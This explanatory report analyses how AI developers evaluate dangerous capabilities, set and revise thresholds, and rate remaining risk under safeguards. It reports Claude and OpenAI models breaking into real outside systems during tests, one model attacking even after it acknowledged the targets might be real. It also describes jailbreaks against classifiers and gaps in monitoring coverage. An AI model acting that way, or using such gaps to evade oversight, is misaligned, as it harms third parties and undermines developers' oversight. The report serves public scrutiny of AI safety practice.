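| Probability that the model is dangerous if it passes | 62% | 92% |
| Probability that the model is dangerous if it fails | 2% | 30% |

If the model fails the easy test, the developer can be fairly confident that it is harmless, because almost any dangerous model would have passed. If it fails the hard test, there is still a 30% chance that it is dangerous. Dangerous models fail the hard test fairly often because the testers make mistakes in the setup, the model is unlucky, or the test demands something a real attacker would not need.

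Developers have moved to harder tests because current models pass most of the easy ones. Passing a harder test is strong evidence of danger, but findings of low risk now depend on models failing these tests, and failure is weaker evidence of safety.

A hard test of the wrong kind is weak evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, even when the model does well on it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The test measures how well a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated rather than human.

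Those objections are fair, since a model that can fool other software may be much less persuasive to people. But the simulated targets would have been just as unrealistic if the model had scored below the range, so a developer that discounts a high score for this reason shouldn't be much reassured by a low one. The best way to avoid treating high and low scores differently is to decide before the test what each result would mean.

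### Acting before there is proof

When tests can't place a model below a threshold, a developer can make a precautionary designation, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse. It had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as having High biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

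In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. At the start of September, OpenAI concluded that the model was at the Critical level. A developer that had waited for that conclusion before preparing would have lost about a month.

The case for precaution is that wrongly clearing a model could do far more harm than wrongly suspecting it. If Anthropic was wrong to suspect Opus 4, some biologists had harmless questions blocked, whereas wrongly clearing the model might have helped someone make a weapon. It therefore makes sense to add safeguards even at a fairly low probability of danger, and establishing whether the model has really crossed the threshold becomes less important. Anthropic now says that it may analyse a threshold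 in less detail if the safeguards are already in place. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview met the threshold for known weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

This saves effort, but outsiders learn less about what the model can do. A model "treated as" having crossed a threshold might be just short of it or far beyond it. If the safeguards later prove weaker than the developer thought, the difference will matter a great deal, but nobody will have measured it carefully.

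Developers are also less cautious about their higher thresholds. In its June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated the underlying model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had been more cautious about the lower threshold in 2025, when it treated Opus 4 as having crossed it because it was unsure whether the model had.

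Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It had identified weaknesses that it considered disqualifying, so it may have had less doubt than it did about Opus 4. It also expanded its biological safeguards for Fable 5 and later applied them to Opus 5.5, which provided some of the benefit of a precautionary designation without the label. Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 5.5 partly on the model's failure to improve on several of those weaknesses since Mythos 5.1. This argument is clear and can be checked, but it will no longer hold once a model improves on them.

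### Ruling out automated research

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability has become weakest for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross what was then its lower threshold for research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it warned that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore did some of what crossing the threshold would have required. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

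Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, which gave it more margin. It described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate the research, and hoped to develop new methods of assessment as the current ones saturated. The evidence by then included a small staff survey. METR's reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's original evidence alone. They agreed with it only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

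By April, Mythos Preview was improving faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI's help with research and placed the model below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Many of Anthropic's most objective tests were saturated, which left performance trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and staff reports, which it called inherently subjective.

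In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5. It said the two models had similar research abilities and that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

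In the Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September, Anthropic again found the model far from substituting for its research staff. It wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the speed of progress that it could attribute to AI. External testing was consistent with this.

The finding about staff is still an argument from inability, because it identifies work that people do and the model can't. The finding about speed is only that Anthropic hasn't detected a doubling, and its measurements are noisy. The interval on METR's later estimate of the speedup, 1.5 to 2.8, suggests how noisy, and a measure that imprecise could easily miss a true doubling. The words "sustained" and "attribute to AI" make a crossing even harder to show, since Anthropic has to wait to see whether a speedup lasts and then work out what caused it.

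It has become harder for a developer to place a model below the threshold by attributing the acceleration in its research to causes other than AI. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and judged that AI was responsible for most of it as of October 2026. METR had access to the company's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

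The next system card, for Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), credited the models with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. In the card, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all its research staff. Both claims can be true, because a proof is easy to check and much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth trying. Still, testers have few concrete tasks left on which to show that a model with these achievements falls short. In a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) rejects the card's finding that the model was below the threshold.

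Anthropic's earlier stock market filings help explain why it then declared the threshold met without waiting for test results. In October, the company had warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the acceleration had occurred. Zinner found that on 2 November the company amended the warning to add that this had already happened.

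## How remaining risk is judged after safeguards

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to contribute to the harm. To argue that the risk is low, the developer then has to show that the safeguards will work.

The risk that remains after safeguards is hard to establish once and for all, because a safeguard can stop working when somebody changes a setting. The risk can also differ between two copies of one model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Any difference in risk between them must come from the safeguards or the people who have access.

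### The safeguards against known weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic gave the risk from known chemical and biological weapons a single rating, but justified it differently for two models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model, Anthropic relied on little more than training it to refuse harmful requests and giving people a way to report vulnerabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rating depended on stronger protections.

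Classifiers are the main barrier. In Anthropic's design from 2024, one set checks what the user writes and another scores the model's answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut off a dangerous answer. Attackers try to get past the classifiers with jailbreaks, which phrase or disguise a request so that the safeguards miss it. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks through its own adversarial testing and pays outsiders who find them.

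Anthropic doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak. It worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. This focus makes sense if an attacker needs help with many questions. In the earlier example, an attacker who could rephrase a question 20 times had a 64% chance of getting an answer. The chance of getting answers to ten different questions this way is only about 1%, but with a universal jailbreak the attacker could get answers to most of them.

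The argument is weaker if the attacker is stuck on just one step. Mowshowitz objects that some attackers may have only one or a few bottlenecks, which a single conversation could get them past. In the example, such an attacker would have the 64% chance.

Monitoring comes after the classifiers. Under the 2024 design, a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. Staff then patch the jailbreaks they discover. This can limit how long a jailbreak keeps working, but it can't take back an answer an attacker has already read. Anthropic also searches for jailbreaks circulating publicly. Mowshowitz observes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other sources, which suggests that the company's own search misses a fair number.

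Some users, such as vaccine researchers, have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt them after staff vet them manually. Preventing misuse by these users then depends mostly on the vetting.

Finally, Anthropic protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Its planned controls included requiring several people to approve access and planting fake weights as bait. But since May 2025 its security standard has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders under pressure from a state. Mowshowitz notes that nation-state attackers were still out of scope in August 2026.

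This exclusion matters less for known weapons than it might seem, because that threat comes from individuals and small groups with limited resources, who probably couldn't steal the weights themselves. But they could still benefit if a state stole the weights and then lost control of them.

Taking all these protections together, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

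### How good the safeguards have to be

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a different standard. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, the model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

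"Minimizing" a risk would mean making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" minimizing it allows OpenAI to stop earlier, at a point it doesn't specify. A finding that the safeguards are sufficient shows that the model passed, but not by how much.

Anthropic rates each threat and then weighs the risks against the benefits. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business as a frontier developer let it do useful things such as safety research and informing the public about AI. This approach is more informative than a pass, but it doesn't set a limit on risk either. The same test would allow more risk if the expected benefits grew, and Anthropic estimates both the risks and the benefits itself.

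For automated research, it is not even clear what a sufficient safeguard would be. GovAI explains that when Anthropic reaches this threshold, it commits to pursuing goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. The company describes these as "no hard commitments". Mowshowitz lists the four goals that were relevant in August:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
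- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems
- assess the models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding jailbreaks internally than the participants in the bug bounty programmes

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to achieving all four goals, and that achieving them would still be inadequate. Good security might prevent the theft of a model, but it wouldn't stop the model's owner from gaining too much power. He has a point, because Anthropic itself worries that the balance of power could shift even while people remain in control of the AI. None of the four goals would slow the research or spread its benefits more widely. The problem became more pressing in November, when Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold.

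### The ratings in February and August

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | "Very low but not negligible" | Low |
| Automated research | "Very low" | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" (Anthropic later revised this to low) | Low but not negligible, for both kinds of weapon |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Low but not negligible, for both kinds of weapon |

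The August ratings given here for automated research and weapons come from Mowshowitz's account of the report. He adds that Anthropic again stressed its substantial uncertainty about weapons. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule, the next report should appear by about February 2027.

Every threat that Anthropic had rated "very low" in February was "low" by August. Novel weapons were already rated "low" in February, even though Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was much further from being able to help with them than with known weapons. One reason is that a novel weapon could do far more damage. Another is that the only safeguard the February summary lists against novel weapons is continued monitoring of what the models can do, with the classifiers mentioned only as a possible future measure. If Anthropic had misjudged the model's ability, it was not counting on anything else to keep the risk down.

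In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic therefore used "very low" for at least two levels of risk that it considered different.

Anthropic also disclosed in April that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but it warned that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It expected to need faster work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

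In June, the summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed the alignment risk as "low", while a later section listed it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. This was presumably an editing mistake, but it would have been easier to notice if the ratings had been probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

By August the rating had changed to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the previous rating and attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An instance of Claude that reviewed the draft and had access to internal documents reported that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

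Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic could still call the overall risk "very low". Anthropic rated the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than this one part of it. He would have been inclined to call the overall risk "medium", though he admits that nobody has strictly defined these ratings, so any conclusion rests partly on intuition.

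### What the words leave open

When Anthropic introduced risk reports in February, it said they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings don't contain any numbers.

Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. Most people would call both chances very low, but many would accept only the second.

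People in other fields use similar words for very different probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10%. A 10% chance of 10 million deaths would mean a million expected deaths, and no developer would knowingly publish a rating of "very low" for that risk.

Words are also hard to multiply, as Anthropic's three-factor formula for misaligned models requires. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, collects the ratings that Anthropic gives to these factors:

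| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to certain situations | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with probability, as low | Low |

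In the second row, if "very low" means 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat low" means 10%, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the problem exists and the safeguards miss it. If the terms mean 1 in 100 and 50%, the chance is 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. Both seem like fair readings of the words.

The factors also depend on each other. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of a hidden problem, and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If it is false, those figures rise to 20% and 90%. Multiplying only the first pair of figures gives 0.1%, but the weighted average over both cases is about 1%, mostly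 from the unlikely case in which the claim is false.

Anthropic can produce numbers when it wants to. In the August report it estimated how likely a catastrophe with a novel weapon was, and Mowshowitz sets out the figures:

- The chance that a given threat actor tries to make such a weapon is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt succeeds is also 1% to 10%.
- The chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade.

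Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz cites overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

The top of this range is 400 times the bottom. If such a weapon killed 50 million people, the expected toll would be between 250 and 100,000 deaths a year. These figures seem to describe the threat as a whole rather than just the part that Anthropic's models add, so they don't show what the company means by "low". But they did make it possible to argue about specifics. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, given the history of accidents with dangerous pathogens. He also points out that even a 2% risk per decade would be extremely important to contain.

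### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators also describe acceptable risk in words, but they attach numbers to them. In the United States and Europe, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

Regulators based this figure on experience. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them. The assumption of 100 was arbitrary, but anyone can see where it enters the calculation.

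The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for each reactor is no more than one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of operation, and no more than one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years.

Engineers can't test a single reactor for 10,000 years, so they estimate how often each pump or valve fails and combine the results. These estimates can be wrong, but the industry's record offers a rough check. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Even counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, there have been five cases of severe core damage, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This doesn't show that American reactors break the guideline, since four of the five were in other countries. But it would be a good reason to question a claim that the world's reactors had met it. The record couldn't be used in this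 way to check a claim that the risk was "very low", because that claim gives no number to compare it with.

AI developers have a reasonable explanation for not using such limits. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, developers have few failure rates to work from, and many of the harms depend on attackers who change their methods. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker can respond to a fix by looking for another weakness. Developers also replace their models every few months, so they can't build up decades of experience with one design.

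This is a good argument against pretending to know that a model's risk is 1 in 437,000, but a weaker one against defining terms like "very low". Anthropic could state that "very low" means less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a million deaths, and add that it is only 70% confident that its models meet this standard. This would take no more data than it has now, and readers could tell how much risk the company was prepared to call very low.

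### The classifiers that were off

The February rating for known weapons assumed that the classifiers were running, but for eleven months they didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors generated 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these contractors. The Next Web reports that many had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

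This failure affected several layers at once because a single setting at Anthropic turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a year, classifiers stop 95% of them, and monitoring catches 80% of the rest in time. If the two layers fail independently, only 10 requests get through. But if 1% of the dangerous requests came through a channel with that setting, about 10 more would get through, roughly doubling the total. An attacker who knew about the channel would send every request through it.

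Anthropic found no clear misuse in the 133 million exchanges, but this is weaker evidence than that number might suggest, because what it can show depends on how many of the 50,000 contractors wanted to build a weapon. If none did, the method used earlier for test results rules out a rate of would-be attackers above about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million users would have 600 of them. The true rate is surely much lower, but the contractors' behaviour doesn't show this.

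Access controls failed in a separate incident. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used it to run models for purposes outside their work. For roughly two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

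Anthropic was right to raise its risk estimate for February even though it found no harm, because a danger can exist before anyone discovers it and without causing harm. The revision also shows how much a "very low" rating can depend on how well the company knows its own systems.

### Models that attacked real systems

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in fell far below OpenAI's severity threshold, but containment failed. Many arguments for low risk depend on containment, especially while a company is testing a model with its other safeguards off.

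The incident led Anthropic to search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet.

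Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into somebody else's systems. Anthropic didn't know this when it rated the model's risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" in the February report.

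The models probably behaved this way partly because they believed the targets were fake, but Anthropic found evidence against this explanation in at least one case. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

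Anthropic considers the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. This counts against the most frightening interpretation, in which a model pursues a hidden plan of its own. It is less reassuring about the damage a model might do while pursuing an assigned goal, since one that will break into a stranger's computer to finish a test might do something much worse to finish a more important task.

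The incidents also raise doubts about Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model. The company reasons that a model would usually have to try something harmful many times, that some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. Mowshowitz explains that one of Anthropic's monitors reads a random 25% of the internal coding activity in which a model might take a consequential action. If that monitor detects half of the harmful attempts it reads, it has a 12.5% chance of catching a single attempt, but a 93% chance of catching at least one in 20.

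That protects well against a model that needs 20 attempts, but poorly against an action that does permanent damage the first time, and not at all in places the monitor doesn't cover. Alerts can also be lost at a second stage, which cuts false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the real problems too. Some filter is necessary because staff review only about 50 cases a week.

Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in many tests, and nobody noticed until OpenAI's incident prompted a search. Mowshowitz therefore asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice a serious problem. Anthropic could reply that its monitors watch everyday internal use more closely than tests, so the lapse is weak evidence about how well they work. Watching tests less closely is still a weakness, because developers deliberately switch off other safeguards in tests to see what a model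 can do.

### What a record without catastrophe can show

No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale that these companies worry about, but this is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and considers these equally likely. Three years without a catastrophe should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 58%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 by the usual 95% standard would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

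Even this is too generous, because the past few years weren't repeated trials of the same thing. The models of 2023 couldn't do most of what worries developers now, so their harmlessness is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 are harmless.

Smaller incidents are much more informative because there are enough of them to count. Anthropic found three break-ins in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. In the AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, a model acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The settings and some of the models differed, and the Institute deliberately gave the models internet access. Still, with rates this far apart, a developer shouldn't assume that a low rate in one setting will carry over to another.

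Finding few small incidents is also better evidence of safety than finding no catastrophes, if the search is thorough. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly strong evidence that such break-ins were rare in the activity Anthropic had recorded. The search can't cover unlogged activity, and it depends on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models.

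## How thresholds are revised and made to depend on rivals

If a developer places one model below a threshold and later places a more capable one below it, the danger has stayed within the same limit only if the developer left the threshold unchanged. Suppose a model scores 60 on some measure of dangerous ability when the threshold is 50, and its successor scores 70 after the developer has raised the threshold to 80. The older model was above the threshold and the newer one is below it, even though the newer one is more dangerous.

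This is a practical problem because developers revise their frameworks often. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026.

### The main changes and the reasons given

Anthropic keeps a changelog at the end of its policy, and OpenAI explained its 2025 revision in an announcement. These are the changes that matter most for comparing findings over time:

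| Date | Change | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic: a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help now leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, this ability did not call for the stronger safeguards |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI: drops the Low and Medium capability levels and keeps High and Critical | The two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments |
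| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic: excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard | The main threats do not depend on employees stealing a model |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic: gives up its unilateral commitment to pause | If one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic: redefines a doubling in the speed of AI progress | Readers could confuse it with a doubling of researchers' productivity |
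| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic: rewords the threshold for novel weapons | "to better track the threat model of concern" |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic: also compares AI progress with its fastest past rate | Progress that is steady or slowing should not count, even if AI is holding it up |

OpenAI's reason for dropping the Low and Medium levels is sensible if reaching them triggered no action. But the old scale could show a model moving from Low to Medium. Both are now grouped as below High, so outsiders get less warning that a model's abilities are growing.

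In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats covered by the model's security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the threat from known weapons involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This is reasonable for a thief who keeps the model, but an insider who posted it online would give everyone unguarded access, and Anthropic could not patch the stolen copy as it can a jailbreak.

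The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment on the grounds that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, they would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. When it dropped the commitment, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

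Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had three wordings in less than five months. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic replaced this historical baseline with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

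The July revision made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose AI capabilities rose by at most 10 points a year on some index in the past. A chip shortage would have slowed this to 6, but AI's help with research raises it to 12. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April threshold. It is only 1.2 times the fastest past rate, so it doesn't meet the July one. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, and in this example AI is mostly making up for a slowdown. That seems right, but the company would also depend heavily on AI for its research, which the July threshold wouldn't capture.

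At least one of Anthropic's revisions was unfavourable to the company. Anthropic believes its threshold for misaligned models, as revised in 2026, would include several of its past models. But when a model meets this threshold, the company mostly has to describe its models and monitoring in risk reports, so including those models added little burden.

The timing of some revisions looks bad. Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before it released Opus 4, replaced the research threshold two weeks after its warning about Opus 4.6, and reworded the novel-weapons threshold two weeks before the system card for Mythos 5. We would see this pattern if a company moved its thresholds to suit its models, but also if an honest company discovered what was wrong with a threshold when it first had to apply it to a difficult case. The timing alone can't show which happened, so it helps to look at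 what one of these revisions changed.

### The novel-weapons threshold and Mythos 5

The old wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and the new wording took effect on 26 May.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars |
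| Size of the harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| What the model is compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold also includes weapons that would do about as much damage as COVID-19, but a model that helps a great deal no longer meets it unless the model can replace an expert.

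On 9 June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the new threshold, although it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, planned how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three microbiologists' teams beat all three plant disease teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours.

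Six teams are too few to establish much, since the generalists would take the top two places a fifth of the time by chance if the two groups were equally good. The result also does not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without AI. Still, it suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise, and Anthropic accepted that replacing a world-class expert "may now be possible in a few areas".

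On the other side, Mythos 5 rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered new, and it tended to carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, all five teams produced plans with critical gaps. These weaknesses are good reason to doubt that the model can replace a leading scientist, but much less reason to doubt that it can help one. The result therefore depends largely on whether the threshold requires the model to help a scientist or to substitute for one.

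In the system card, Anthropic gave no finding for Mythos 5 under the old wording. But it wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes very close to meeting the old requirement of significant help. It is less clear whether the model met the requirement about harm, because a model might help with a weapon as bad as COVID-19 but not with one far worse. Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic would have struggled to rule that out.

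Anthropic's stated reason for the new wording, that it better tracks the threat, has some merit. Suppose two teams in the world have the necessary specialist, and each has a 1% chance per year of building such a weapon. Another 20 teams have money but no specialist, and each has a 0.01% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.022 a year. A model that replaces the specialist gives all 22 teams a 1% chance, which raises the expected number tenfold to 0.22. A model that only helps, tripling every team's chance, raises it to 0.066.

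Replacing the specialist is the greater danger in this example, so a threshold for it makes sense. But tripling the risk of a pandemic is also serious, and the new threshold doesn't cover it. Anthropic could have kept the old threshold and added the new one above it. Before the revision, it had already used a similar test when it asked whether Mythos Preview could match a top research team. This supports the view that Anthropic revised the text to match what it already considered the real danger, although it probably had some results for Mythos 5 by 26 May, given that the card runs to more than 300 pages.

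The finding had a limited effect on the safeguards against misuse, because the extra biological classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public version, are close to what Anthropic's plan calls for when a model crosses the threshold. The finding mattered more for security. For models above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos 5 card that a determined and sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing it. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to discuss in its next risk report whether it met the recommended standard, which it probably did not.

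### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic also wrote that it did not think states were prioritising such a theft, or that the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. The comparison with other models is about marginal risk, the risk that one company's models add to what everyone else's already pose. Absolute risk is all the risk that the company's models pose, including any that other models already pose.

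Marginal and absolute risk are both useful to consider. Marginal risk helps determine whether one company should release a model when it can't influence what others do. A government that could regulate every developer would care mostly about absolute risk, which matters for whether the world is safe with models like this in it.

When dangerous help is available from several developers, each one's marginal risk can be low while the total risk is high. Suppose an attacker tries the models of n companies in turn, and each company's safeguards have an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance that the attacker gets help somewhere is 1 − 0.5^n, and any one company adds 0.5^n to that chance.

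| Number of companies | Chance that the attacker gets help | Added by any one company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 |
| 5 | 97% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

With ten companies, each could truthfully report that withdrawing its model would make almost no difference, because the attacker would still be nearly certain to get help from the others. The ten marginal risks add up to only about 1 percentage point, so a reader who summed the companies' figures would still miss almost all of the danger.

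The same arithmetic weakens the incentive to improve. If one of five companies cuts its failure rate from 50% to 10%, the attacker's chance falls only from 97% to 94%. If all five do it, the chance falls to 41%. Each company therefore sees a large cost for a small benefit when it acts alone. This is a real collective action problem, and Anthropic cites it.

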